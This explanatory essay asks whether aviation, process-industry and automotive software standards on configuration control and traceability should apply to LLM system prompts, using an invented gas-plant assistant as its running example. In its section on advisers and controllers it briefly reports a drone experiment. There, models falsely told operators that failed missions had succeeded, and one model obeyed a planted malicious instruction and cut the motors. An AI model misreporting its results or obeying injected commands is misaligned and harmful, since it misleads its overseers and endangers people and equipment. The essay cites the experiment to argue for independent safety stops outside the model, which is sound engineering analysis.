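# Should safety-critical software rules on configuration management and traceability apply to prompts?

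## Prompts, safety-relevant decisions and the standards for certified software

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers steer it with a prompt, the text it receives each time it runs. Some of that text may come from a user, but the system's standing behaviour normally depends on the system prompt, a fixed set of instructions that a developer writes and the software sends with every request. Developers often call these instructions just "the prompt". Editing one sentence in them can change what the system does without any change to the code.

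Standards for software in aircraft, chemical plants and cars require engineers to give every item that shapes a system's behaviour an identity and a version, and to change it only through a controlled process. Engineers must also link each item to the requirement it serves and the tests that check it, and show that they can trust the tools that produced it. These rules developed around code that does the same thing each time it gets the same input. Whether they should also cover prompts has become a practical question, because researchers and companies now put language models close to machinery.

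### An assistant in a gas plant

Take an invented gas plant. Detectors across the site measure flammable gas in the air and report it as a percentage of the lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration that can ignite. For methane the limit is about 5% of the air by volume, so a reading of 20% means roughly 1% gas. When a reading jumps or a fault appears, the plant's software sends a record of the event to a language model, and the model's answer, a label with a short explanation, appears on the control-room screen. The operator decides what to do. The prompt has five lines:

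1. You assist the control-room operator of a gas plant.
2. Label each event SHUTDOWN, INVESTIGATE or LOG.
3. Recommend SHUTDOWN if two or more detectors in one zone read above 20% of the lower explosive limit.
4. Treat a bypassed detector as unavailable, not as reading zero.
5. Keep explanations under 25 words.

Line 4 exists because technicians bypass a detector (take it out of the alarm logic) while they clean or calibrate it, and a bypassed detector may read zero even when surrounded by gas. Suppose a zone has three detectors, two reading 24% and 22% and the third on bypass. Line 3 gives SHUTDOWN. If the second reading were 8% instead, only one detector would be over the threshold, and the third could be surrounded by gas. The prompt does not make clear which label applies. INVESTIGATE seems sensible, but a cautious engineer could argue for SHUTDOWN.

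The plant also has a separate hard-wired trip, an electrical circuit that can shut the process down with no language model involved.

### How a prompt becomes an output

The plant's software first joins the five lines and the event record into one text. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. The model is a formula with up to billions or trillions of constants, called weights. In training, its supplier repeatedly adjusted the weights until the formula predicted the next token well across a huge body of text, then adjusted them further towards answers that people or automatic graders scored highly. The formula uses the tokens so far to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text. It then runs the formula again on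 the longer text, and repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end.

The pick usually involves chance. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the developer can often choose. Suppose the model is about to write its label, and for simplicity let each label be one token. With scores of 4 for SHUTDOWN, 3 for INVESTIGATE and 0 for LOG, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%. If the software sent that same event a hundred times, some 28 of the answers would be something other than SHUTDOWN. Halving the temperature raises SHUTDOWN to 88%. A temperature close to zero all but removes the dice, but it does nothing for the scores: if INVESTIGATE happened to score highest, the model would now be wrong every time. The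 randomness is deliberate. Engineers usually build it in so that a model does not always give the same response to the same input, according to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight partner agencies.

A processor executes a comparison written in code, but nothing in this procedure executes line 3 of the prompt. That sentence is just more input to the formula, and when it works, it does so by shifting the scores. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes an experiment in which eleven language models flew simulated aircraft. One mission told them to hold position for about ten seconds. The hold lasted between 8 and 12 seconds in only 26 of 110 trials, and it ended before 8 seconds in 53. A timer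 in code would have made the task trivial, but the models had no clock to consult.

A developer controls only part of this. Ramos Silva and Burke wrote the mission prompts, the descriptions of 98 tools that a model could call (about 23,000 tokens, sent with every request) and the harness, the loop of ordinary code that passes text to the model and carries out the tool calls it returns. They rented most of the models, which ran on the suppliers' computers. A developer who rents a model can choose it by name and adjust a few settings, but cannot see the weights, the training data or the serving software, and the supplier may change some of these without saying so. Running a model with published weights on one's own machine solves part of the problem because the developer then holds the file, although how the supplier trained it remains mostly unknown. Such a model can also be much less capable.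 Three small models that Ramos Silva and Burke ran on a laptop each passed at most two of eight missions.

### Advisers and controllers

A decision is safety-relevant if it can cause, prevent or worsen harm, either directly or through a person who relies on it. In the gas plant, putting the label LOG on a real leak is a safety-relevant decision, even though the model cannot move a valve. This definition is a little wider than some others. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) calls an action safety-critical if its failure could kill people, badly damage property or harm the environment, and it is mainly about systems that act on their own.

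The drone models are controllers in this sense: their outputs become commands to an autopilot, with no person in between. Of 1,037 scored trials, including 27 flights by real quadcopters in netted cages, 124 failed, and in 62 of those failures the model told the operator that the mission had succeeded. Before a dangerous command such as cutting the motors, the server asked the model to confirm by returning a one-time code. After reading a planted malicious instruction, one model returned the code and cut the motors in all ten of its trials on the main test, with the simulated aircraft on the ground each time. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that emergency stops and similar functions belong in independent, deterministic mechanisms outside the model.

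An AI adviser makes a recommendation, and a person decides whether to act on it. CISA and its partners list support for operators' decisions among the established and potential uses of AI in plants, though they place language models mostly in business networks, away from the process equipment. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, because the models can fabricate plausible but false information.

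Guidance from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), suggests that safety rules can apply to an adviser even when a human makes the final decision. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a safety function can consist of a sensor, the alarm it feeds, the operator's response and the valve or switch that the operator works. If the plant credits this combination with cutting the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to ten, HSE treats it as a low-integrity safety function. Above a factor of ten, HSE treats it as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic trip, which must meet much stricter requirements.

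If the gas plant's risk assessment assumes that operators will shut down when they see SHUTDOWN, the label and the prompt used to produce it are part of a safety function. Even if the assessment doesn't rely on the assistant to reduce risk, the assistant's errors can still do harm. CISA warns that operators who rely on an AI system may miss critical safety information whenever the system misses it.

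### Three standards and how they bind

Fisher and colleagues distinguish between regulations, certification and standards, which people often confuse. Regulations are rules that an acknowledged authority sets. Certification is an independent body's finding that a system complies with them. Standards are documents, usually written by panels of experts, that give guidance on proving compliance. The three documents discussed below are standards in this sense, and each gets its authority from an outside source.

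**DO-178C** covers aircraft software. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, issued it in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent text as ED-12C. An aircraft maker must satisfy the airworthiness regulations before it can sell a design. FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, recognises DO-178C as one acceptable way to do so for software. The circular is not a regulation, but an applicant who takes this route must follow the circular in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), from Europe's aviation regulator, takes the same approach and requires anyone who prefers another method to show that it gives an equivalent level of software safety.

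The assurance level sets how rigorous the development must be. It depends on how severe the consequences of a software failure could be, regardless of how likely the failure is. Level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic, Level B where it could be hazardous, Level C where it could be major, Level D where it could be minor, and Level E where it would have no effect on safety. The developer must meet 71 objectives at Level A, 26 at Level D and none at Level E.

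**IEC 61508** is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issues it, and committees in particular industries adapt it. IEC 61511, for the process industries, is the version closest to the gas plant. The edition of IEC 61508 in force dates from 2010. According to IEC (2026), voting on the final text of a third edition, whose scope now addresses artificial intelligence, closed on 13 November 2026.

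Its grades are safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and they do depend on likelihood. Engineers estimate how often a hazard would cause an accident with no protection, decide how often they could tolerate that accident, and divide the first frequency by the second. Suppose a leak big enough to explode would occur once in 20 years at the gas plant, and the company will accept one explosion in 10,000 years. The plant's protection must cut the risk by a factor of 500, which means failing no more than once in every 500 times it is needed. For functions that act only on rare demands, SIL 1 covers failure probabilities between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, SIL 2 between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, so a trip that provided all the protection would need SIL 2. If the trip cut the risk by a factor of only 100, the plant would need a further factor of 5 from something else, and a label plus an alert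 operator might look like a cheap way to get it. Relying on them would make the assistant part of a low-integrity safety function on HSE's scale.

IEC publications are recommendations that become binding when a regulator relies on them. In Britain, HSE's *Functional safety* calls the British edition of IEC 61508 the general benchmark of good practice, and HSE's *Discipline guidance* says inspectors use IEC 61511 to judge whether a process plant has complied with the law. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers who handle highly hazardous chemicals to document that their equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", but lets them choose which ones. OSHA's enforcement director accepted the US version of IEC 61511 as one such practice in a letter quoted in Control Global's *OSHA endorses ISA-84 standards*.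 Under OSHA's *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (2016), an employer who departs from an applicable "shall" in a standard it has adopted is presumed to be in violation, but can explain why its own approach is also good practice.

**ISO 26262**, from the International Organization for Standardization, adapts IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. The current edition dates from 2018 and has twelve parts. Most engineers encounter it through contracts, because carmakers require their suppliers to follow it. Its automotive safety integrity levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D. Engineers assign them by rating each hazardous event on three scales: how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the driver or others could avoid the harm. Only an event with the worst rating on all three scales gets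 ASIL D. The third scale has some bearing on advisers, because it lowers the level only as far as people can realistically step in.

### Why the standards judge the process

None of these standards lets a developer simply test the finished software and report a failure rate, because software failures are what engineers call systematic. A defect is there from the day someone writes it, and it causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur, which may be never. Valves, by contrast, fail by wearing out, and engineers can work out how often from records of many valves.

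Testing alone cannot rule out systematic failures at the rates that matter. In IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition's first part, the strictest target for a function that works continuously is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of operation. The draft states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it allows a developer who has met all the standard's requirements to claim that the safety function achieves its target. Those requirements rest on experience and engineering judgement about which working methods keep defects out. The number attached to the safety level is therefore only partly a measurement of hardware, because it also depends on the developer having followed the required methods.

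DO-178C goes further and attaches no failure probability to software. The FAA describes its contents as objectives for each process, activities that satisfy those objectives, and descriptions of the evidence. The processes include planning, coding, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. Zietsman (2026) points out in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code no requirement calls for counts as a certification finding even if it works correctly, because nobody can say why it is there.

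### The question in dispute

People disagree about whether this discipline makes sense for a prompt. Zietsman accepts that aviation's rules break down for an AI system as a whole, because sampling means that a fixed model can give different outputs for identical inputs. But Zietsman argues that the prompt is a static document, which an assessor can examine as strictly as any other specification, whatever the model later does with it. Ramos Silva and Burke would rest no safety claim on the model, only on an assured monitor and stop beneath it, so a developer who follows them has less reason to certify the wording of an instruction. A prompt also does not fit neatly among the things that DO-178C already names, such as requirements, source code and parameter data items (data that changes how software behaves without changing the code). In the gas plant, the question is whether an engineer who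 wants to change "20%" to "25%" in line 3, or to reword line 4 so that it reads better, should have to go through the same identification, impact analysis, tracing and retesting as a programmer who edits the logic of a trip. A further question is whether that process would give the same confidence when the text takes effect only through a model that somebody else built and can change.

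## Is a prompt a requirement, source code or configuration data?

Whether the prompt is a requirement, source code or configuration data affects what an engineer has to do before changing "20%" to "25%" in line 3. Some duties are the same for all three. According to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), DO-178C's objectives for configuration management, such as identifying items, controlling changes and archiving, work for data of any nature. A company can therefore number a prompt, store it and control who edits it without deciding which kind of item it is. Verification does depend on that decision, because engineers check requirements, source code and data files against different documents and use different criteria to decide when a check is finished.

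DO-178C attaches specific checks to each of its categories, so it is a useful test for the plant's five lines even though it does not govern gas plants.

### Requirements and source code

*Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, by AdaCore, which makes compilers for safety-critical software, describes how requirements lead to source code. High-level requirements define the expected behaviour of the complete software, whatever its internal structure. Engineers refine them into requirements for each component, the most detailed of which are the low-level requirements. Programmers translate the low-level requirements and the architecture into source code, which a compiler turns into executable object code for the processor to run.

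Line 4 of the prompt reads like a high-level requirement, because it describes how the assistant should regard a bypassed detector without specifying a method. Line 3 is closer to a low-level requirement, because a programmer could turn it into a comparison and a count after asking a question or two, such as whether both readings have to be high at the same time.

But nobody translates line 3 into anything before the plant's software sends it to the model. If that sentence is the requirement, an assessor has no separate implementation to compare it with and would be checking the prompt against itself. Much of the verification in DO-178C consists of comparing source code with low-level requirements and object code with high-level ones.

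Calling the prompt source code avoids this. *Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues for a similar position. It uses "promptware" for software in which prompts do part of the work of code and the language model is the runtime environment, the layer that runs the program. Developers now write most prompts by trial and error. The paper argues that prompts should instead go through the usual stages of software engineering, from requirements to testing and monitoring.

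Chen and colleagues also list ten ways in which promptware differs from ordinary software, several of which would worry an assessor. An engineer can work out from a program's text what it will do because programming languages have defined semantics, but natural language has neither defined semantics nor a universal standard of correctness. Programmers can look up what a runtime environment can do, while a model's limits are unclear and change between versions. If a programmer leaves half of a comparison out of a trip's code, the compiler rejects it. If someone cuts line 3 off after "lower explosive", the model will still produce a label, and it will probably guess the missing word correctly, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

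Dingler (2026) presents a stricter version of the same idea in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*. Dingler separates the skill of wording a good prompt from "programmatic prompting", the discipline of managing prompts as source artefacts with an owner, a version history and a written specification. One example is a prompt that summarises customer-support tickets. Its three lines of wording are accompanied by a version number, input and output formats, and a contract that requires the model's severity grades to agree with a written rubric on at least 97% of 114 reference tickets. Developers can reword the prompt as they like, as long as it still meets the contract.

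This puts the requirement outside the prompt and makes the wording an implementation of it, so the assessor can again compare the two. The drawback is that the requirement becomes a percentage. Because the sample is small, a prompt that passes Dingler's contract with three errors in 114 could still have a true error rate of about 7%, which may be fine for support tickets.

Dingler also ran a small experiment in which a language model repeatedly rewrote an instruction for grading tickets, with eight tickets as the test. The first version graded six correctly and the best graded seven. No version graded the eighth correctly, because it was on the boundary between two grades and the rubric did not specify which one applied. The gas plant has a similar case in the zone with one detector at 24%, one at 8% and the third on bypass. No wording of line 4 can be right or wrong about that zone until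 someone decides, in a document other than the prompt, which label the zone should get.

Few developers seem to work this way yet. *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 74 software professionals. Of these, 34 followed no guidelines for writing prompts, and three followed standards set by their organisation. About two thirds stopped refining a prompt when the output seemed "good enough". The survey covered prompts that people type to get help with programming, and developers may take more care over a system prompt in a product.

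### A procedure for a person

The five lines look most like instructions to a new employee. Line 1 states the job, and line 4 is the sort of warning a supervisor gives in the first week. Some writers would go further and treat a prompt as a governance document, closer to a company policy than to a program.

If the prompt counted as an operating procedure, DO-178C would not cover it. The standard uses "system" to mean only the airborne equipment, not operators or their procedures, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers. But the reason for excluding procedures does not apply to prompts. A company that writes a procedure can rely on a trained reader who knows what a bypass is for, asks someone when the procedure does not fit the case, and can explain afterwards what they did. The model is part of the equipment, and the plant has no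 comparable grounds for trusting it to handle cases the prompt does not cover.

### Parameter data items

The closest fit to a prompt in DO-178C is the parameter data item. *DO-178C-based parameter data item airworthiness certification strategy* (Zhong, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines this as data that influences how the software behaves without changing the executable object code, and that engineers manage as a separate configuration item. Configuration tables and databases are typical examples. The parameter data item file consists of data elements and their values, in the form that the target computer uses directly.

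Zhong and colleagues, who certify airborne equipment for China's civil aviation authority, distinguish separate files from embedded files, which share a part number with the code. An embedded file goes through certification as part of the software, under whichever objectives for code apply to it. The gas plant's prompt meets both parts of the definition if it sits in its own file with its own version number, but only the first part if a programmer has pasted the same five lines into the program.

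An engine controller shows why the category is useful. *FTP1000 Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020), from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, describes a controller that measures air pressure to work out how much fuel the engine needs. Every pressure sensor is slightly different, so the factory calibrates each one and loads a table of corrections into its controller. The software is Level A, and a sensor error can make the engine flame out. There could be thousands of different tables, too many to verify before certification, so the requirements fix the size of the table and the range of values it may hold. Engineers verify the software with one or a few sample tables, and the factory checks each real table when it tests the finished controller.

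Other standards have similar categories. The counterpart of DO-178C for ground-based air traffic systems uses the term "adaptation data items" for such data. Railway software standards have application data, which adapt general signalling software to one site, for instance by describing its track layout. ISO 26262 has calibration data, which are values that engineers apply after building the software, such as an engine's idle speed. Calibration data must not contain anything executable or interpretable. If a model is a runtime environment that interprets prompts, as Chen and colleagues describe it, this rule might exclude prompts.

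### When engineers may check the data separately

The category is useful because engineers can change and verify the data without verifying the code again. DO-178C allows this only if the high-level requirements specify the structure of the data, the attributes of each element and, where applicable, its value. Zhong and colleagues give name, type, unit and permitted range as examples of what to record for each element. The developer must also show that the code can handle values inside the limits and is robust against data with an invalid structure or invalid attributes (Pothon, 2012, *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*).

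The Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022) explains in a later paper that the data file has to pass two checks of its own. The first requires the file to have the structure defined in the requirements and contain nothing else, and each element to have the correct value and be consistent with the others. A value can be in range and still be unsafe, as in the forum's earlier example of a flight control system whose software rejects rigging data outside the valid range, but where an error within that range could still affect safety. The second check applies at Levels A, B and C and requires evidence that verification has covered every element of the file.

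A prompt in free text fails at the first step, because nobody has written down which texts are allowed. It is tempting to blame the number of possibilities. The five lines come to about 60 tokens, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are

100,000<sup>60</sup> = 10<sup>300</sup>

texts of that length. But a correction table with 100 cells and 1,000 permitted values per cell can also be filled in 10<sup>300</sup> ways, and engineers still manage to verify the software that reads such tables. They can do it because the code treats every permitted value alike. It looks up a number and uses it in a calculation, so tests at the two ends of the range and at some points between them are good evidence about the rest.

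Text has no range, so it has no end points or intermediate values to check. "Treat a bypassed detector as unavailable" and "Ignore bypassed detectors" are both short, grammatical and about the right subject, but a model that follows the second could disregard the bypassed detector and answer LOG when the remaining readings are low. It is also unclear what counts as an element of a prompt for the coverage check. Sentences may be too large a unit, though they seem a natural choice, because deleting the single word "not" from line 4 would reverse its meaning.

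A developer who cannot meet the conditions has to verify the data and the code together. Zhong and colleagues describe a flight data recorder whose developer planned to do this anyway after every change to the data file, even though the file only set how much storage each type of recording received and the software was Level D. The developer wanted to avoid arguing about whether each change affected the code. A developer whose prompt is free text has little choice but to do the same.

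### A template with a few fields

A template is closer to parameter data. Suppose the developer freezes the wording of the prompt and leaves three gaps: the threshold in line 3 (a whole number from 10 to 40), the number of detectors in the same line (two or three), and the word limit in line 5 (15 to 40). Each gap has a name, a type, a unit and a range. Ordinary code can fill the gaps from a small data file and reject a blank or a threshold of 200. Structurally, the three numbers qualify as parameter data, but the frozen wording does not, so the developer has to treat it as part of the implementation.

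The harder condition to meet is showing that the software handles every permitted value, because the software here includes the model. There are 31 × 2 × 26 = 1,612 ways to fill the template. Testing each with 200 events would take 322,400 runs, which is a lot for three numbers but not impossible. Unlike the engine-controller team, the developer can't safely skip the middle of the range, because a model that applies thresholds of 20% and 30% correctly might still misapply 25%. And since the model picks its tokens partly by chance, the runs give an estimated error rate for each filling instead of a pass or fail.

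Doing the comparison in ordinary code rather than in the model would be simpler. If the code counts the detectors above the threshold and sends the model only the result, "20%" becomes a parameter data item in the full sense, and the usual methods apply to it. The code could also choose the label SHUTDOWN, leaving the model to write the explanation.

### What developers put in prompts

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026), the largest study of what prompts contain, partly supports the comparison with configuration data. The researchers merged four public collections of system prompts into 407 files from 62 vendors, or 370 after allowing for near-duplicates. A simple program split the prompts into blocks of about a paragraph and categorized each block by the words in it. Instructions about tools and protocols took up 58% of the words, formatting and style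 12.4%, and safety policy 5.4%. Of 4,725 lines with emphatic wording such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", 639 were about the use of tools and 56 about harmful content. The researchers conclude that a system prompt is closer to a configuration file than to a statement of values.

The figures are rough. Most of the files are leaks or reconstructions, and nobody can confirm that they are complete. When Patsakis and colleagues scored a sample of 48 blocks, the program had put 35 in the right category, and its accuracy was slightly lower on the two categories that matter most here. Only 31 of the files, all from Anthropic, are official publications. In five cases, the researchers could compare an official prompt with a leaked version for the same model. Safety policy made up about a third of the official texts but only 9% of the leaked ones, which were five to eight times as long because they included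 instructions for tools.

The 5.4% is also easy to misread, because "safety policy" in this study mostly concerns what a chatbot should refuse to do. Lines 3 and 4 of the gas-plant prompt would probably count as operational instructions, although they are the two lines most likely to matter in a gas leak. In a plant or an aircraft, most of the safety-relevant decisions are in the operational text.

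An ordinary configuration file does not automatically count as a parameter data item. The FAA's *AC 20-115D*, the circular that recognises DO-178C, uses "configuration data" as another name for parameter data items, but under its guidance developers should have established processes for them or set some up. The prompts in the study show few signs of a defined structure with permitted values. An off-the-shelf checking program flagged vague quantities in 87% of them and inconsistent terminology in 81%. Of the 407 prompts, 286 contain one instruction to be brief and another to be thorough, although the two may apply to different situations.

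### The model as a bought-in component

A company that makes an engine controller normally has the source code of the software that reads its correction tables, but the gas plant's prompt goes to a model that the plant's developer almost certainly bought or rented. DO-178C's rules for bought-in software are lenient only at the lower levels. Pothon explains that developers of Level D software no longer have to show low-level requirements or source code as evidence, which made it easier to use commercial products whose vendors don't disclose them. From Level C upwards, developers must show both.

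Even Level D software must meet all the configuration management objectives, including the one for archiving and retrieval, which lets engineers reproduce or retest the software later. A developer can archive downloaded weights but not a rented model.

It is also unclear what would count as a model's source code. Programmers write the software that runs the model, but training produces the weights. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a much smaller system, which estimates how heavy a helicopter is. Its developers put the trained parameters in a parameter data item so that they could retrain the model without changing the certification records for the code. On this view, the prompt and the weights belong to the same category. Weights fit the part about structure better than a prompt does, because a model has a fixed number of them and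 each is a number in a known format, but they fit the part about correct values worse. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that engineers cannot trace what a single parameter does to the output, so nobody can judge whether one weight out of billions is correct.

The helicopter developers ran the training themselves, under a process that EASA has proposed for machine learning, but the buyer of a language model gets a trained model without the record of how it was developed. DO-178C offers another route for such software, which is to argue from its record in service. Pothon lists what this argument needs, including knowledge of the operating environment, the configuration, the known errors and the changes made during service. A popular language model has an extensive record of use, but very little of it comes from gas-plant control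 rooms, and the supplier may not have published the changes.

This applies to a model that runs in the plant. A model that engineers use only to write or check other software would count as a tool and fall under different rules.

### Where the five lines belong

No single category takes the whole prompt.

| Line | Closest category | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Role of the assistant | Operating procedure | A behaviour that someone could test |
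| 2. Three permitted labels | High-level requirement, with a list that could be parameter data | Code that rejects any other label |
| 3. Rule for SHUTDOWN | Low-level requirement containing two parameters | A separate implementation |
| 4. Bypassed detectors | High-level requirement | The label that should result |
| 5. Length of explanations | Low-level requirement containing one parameter | Code that counts the words |

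The strictest treatment that any line of the prompt needs has to cover all five lines until someone shows otherwise, because the model calculates its scores for the label from all of them together. An edit to the word limit in line 5 can therefore change how often the model follows line 3. A tighter limit might also make the model leave out the number of the bypassed detector, which the operator needs. So even if only lines 3 and 4 seem to need strict rules, a developer can't assume that line 5 qualifies for DO-178C's light category, user-modifiable software. The Forum for Aeronautical Software says this category can include parameter data if they have no adverse effect on safety, the crew's workload or the parts of the software that users may not modify. Aviation practice has a similar rule for data files, which normally take the highest assurance level of the software that uses them, although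 a safety analysis can justify a different one.

The developer can still separate the documentation. A requirements document states the required behavior in every case, including a zone with one high reading and one bypassed detector. The wording of the prompt is then an implementation that engineers review and test against that document. The numbers are either treated as parameter data with declared ranges or moved into ordinary code. To change 20% to 25%, an engineer would first change the requirement and get it approved, then confirm that the range allows 25%, and then retest the complete prompt with the model that the plant uses.

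## Configuration identification: what has to be frozen along with the prompt

Suppose the plant's engineer has changed "20%" to "25%" and retested the prompt. A month later, an operator reports that the assistant labelled a real leak LOG. To find out why, the engineer needs to rebuild the assistant as it was when it mislabelled the leak and send it the same event. Configuration management exists largely to make this possible. DO-178C's rules for it assume that the developer can obtain everything that shapes the software's behaviour.

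### The configuration management activities

A developer who follows DO-178C writes a configuration management plan before the main work starts. StrictDoc's template for this plan, *Software Configuration Management Plan*, has headings for identification, baselines, problem reports, changes, status records, archiving, loading, the development environment and supplier control.

Identification means giving every configuration item a unique name and version. NASA's software handbook extends configuration management to tools and data as well as source code. A prompt is easy to name and number, but writing the version in the prompt file itself can cause problems. Programmers often put a source file's version in a comment at the top, which the compiler ignores, but everything in a prompt file goes to the model unless other software strips it out. A first line reading "Version 7, approved 3 March"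 would add a few tokens to every request and might shift the scores a little at each release. The version is safer in the file's name, together with a checksum, a short code that is calculated from every character in the file and so changes if someone alters even a comma.

A baseline records the state of specific items at a given moment. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, a handbook from a company that sells testing tools, explains that engineers may develop an item informally until it enters a baseline, after which they can change it only by creating a new revision through a formal process. The items in a baseline must also be consistent with one another. If version 8 of the prompt adds a fourth label, EVACUATE, and the control-room display recognises only three, the prompt and the display software do not belong in the same baseline.

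Status records show which version of each item is in use and which problems are still open. The engineer at the gas plant should be able to use them to find out which prompt was running in the control room on the day of the leak. Many prompt developers could not find this out for their own systems. Chen and colleagues cite a study of real projects in which developers had documented only 21.9% of their prompt changes.

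Archiving a prompt takes less than a kilobyte. The model's weights are larger, but 70 billion of them at two bytes each come to 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. The processors that run the model may be harder to keep, because manufacturers replace them every few years.

Load control means making sure the equipment runs the version the company approved. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) describe how an inspector checks this before a certification test. The inspector confirms that the files came from the controlled library and that engineers followed the approved instructions for building and loading them, then verifies the part numbers and integrity checks in the equipment itself. The gas plant could automate a similar check by having the assistant's software recalculate the checksums of the prompt and the weights at each start and refuse to run if either differs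 from the record. This would catch a technician's edit to the prompt on the server, made to deal with a complaint and then forgotten.

DO-178C also calls for a record of the development environment so that it can be reproduced later. For ordinary code, the compiler is one of the most important entries. A prompt has no compiler, so most of its record would cover testing: the evaluation suite (a fixed set of events with scoring rules), the program that runs it, and any second language model that grades the explanations. If a supplier updates the grading model, the scores can change even though the assistant is the same.

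### Two levels of control

DO-178C sorts configuration items into two control categories. An item in the lighter category, CC2, must be identified, traceable, protected against unauthorised changes and stored for as long as the rules require. According to Rapita Systems, CC1 adds problem reporting, formal review of changes and a formal release. An item's category can depend on the assurance level, but executable code and parameter data files are in CC1 at every level from A to D, while test results are in CC2.

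By analogy, the prompt, the weights and the sampling settings would go into CC1, and the output of test runs into CC2. Even a prompt edit that only asks for shorter explanations would then need a formal review, because changing line 5 can affect the label. NASA leaves more to the project, which decides what levels of control each item must pass through and who may authorise or make changes at each level.

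IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 have similar requirements without the two categories. IEC 61508 requires developers to identify each item uniquely, prevent unauthorised changes, and keep master copies of the released software, its documentation and its data for as long as the software is in service. ISO 26262 requires engineers to be able, at any time, to identify and reproduce their work products and the conditions under which they created them. Keeping a master copy usable is probably the most demanding of these duties for a plant that may operate for 30 years.

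### A record for the gas-plant assistant

The document that identifies a finished product under DO-178C is the Software Configuration Index, which the FAA traces to section 11.16 of the standard. Section 11.15 describes the matching index for the environment. An index for the full configuration of the gas-plant assistant might look like this, with invented names and numbers:

| Item | Model on the plant's own server | Model that a supplier hosts |
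|---|---|---|
| System prompt | GA-PROMPT 7, checksum 3e81c0 | Same |
| Request format | GA-FORMAT 4: order of the texts, line breaks, markers between them | Same for the plant's part, but the supplier may add text |
| Weights | File name, checksum b7720d, 16-bit numbers | Model name and date |
| Tokenizer | Checksum 51fa9e | Whatever the supplier uses with that model |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, at most 80 tokens | Same, if the supplier offers both settings |
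| Serving software | Program, version, start-up options, one request at a time | Unknown |
| Processor | Type, number, driver version | Unknown |
| Tools | Lookup in the list of bypassed detectors, version 2 | Same |
| Reference documents | Shutdown procedure, revision 12 | Same |
| Plant software | GA-CODE 31, which sends events and displays labels | Same |

Some of these rows are easy to overlook. The request format matters because the serving software usually puts special markers between the developer's instructions and the rest of the input. If an update changes the markers, the same five lines reach the model as a different sequence of tokens. A tool also adds text to the input, because the model has to read a description of what the tool does. In Ramos Silva and Burke's drone experiment, these descriptions were far longer than the gas plant's whole prompt.

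Without the other rows, "GA-PROMPT 7" identifies a piece of text but no particular behaviour. Even for source code, whose meaning the programming language defines, DO-178C developers must record the compiler and archive the object code. Such records are more necessary for the five lines, because their effect depends on the model.

Freezing the model without the prompt would be just as inadequate. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) reports a pilot study that kept one model at temperature 0 and gave it 50 short cases about the use of city streets. The model recommended a compromise in 24% of cases with a prompt by a single author, and in 48% to 52% with prompts from a shared collection. Mushkani wants public bodies to publish prompts as numbered releases, each tied to a deployment configuration. The gas plant would need the same link, so one release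 number should cover the whole table.

### Models that a supplier hosts

In the right-hand column of the table, the entries that most strongly determine the label are a name, a date and several unknowns. The plant has never had a copy of the weights, so it cannot calculate a checksum for them, and it cannot inspect the server that runs them.

Suppliers commonly offer two kinds of model name, aliases and dated names. An alias leads to whichever version the supplier currently recommends, so a plant that uses one can get a new model without editing anything. A dated name normally stays with one set of weights until the supplier retires it. Using a dated name, which developers call pinning, is clearly better for the gas plant, but it fixes only part of the configuration. The supplier may still move the model to different processors, update the serving software or change any text that it adds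 to requests.

Pinning also works only until the supplier retires the old version to free processors for newer ones. In 2025, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. That may be enough for a customer-support chatbot, but it gives a gas plant little time to choose a new model, test it and get it approved. Gas plants usually make major changes to their safety equipment during planned shutdowns, which can be years apart. Retirement terms differ between suppliers and change over time, so the plant would be wise to archive the terms in force along with the record.

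Once the supplier has retired the model, the engineer investigating the LOG label can't rerun the event. The supplier may well have kept the weights, but the customer can't use them.

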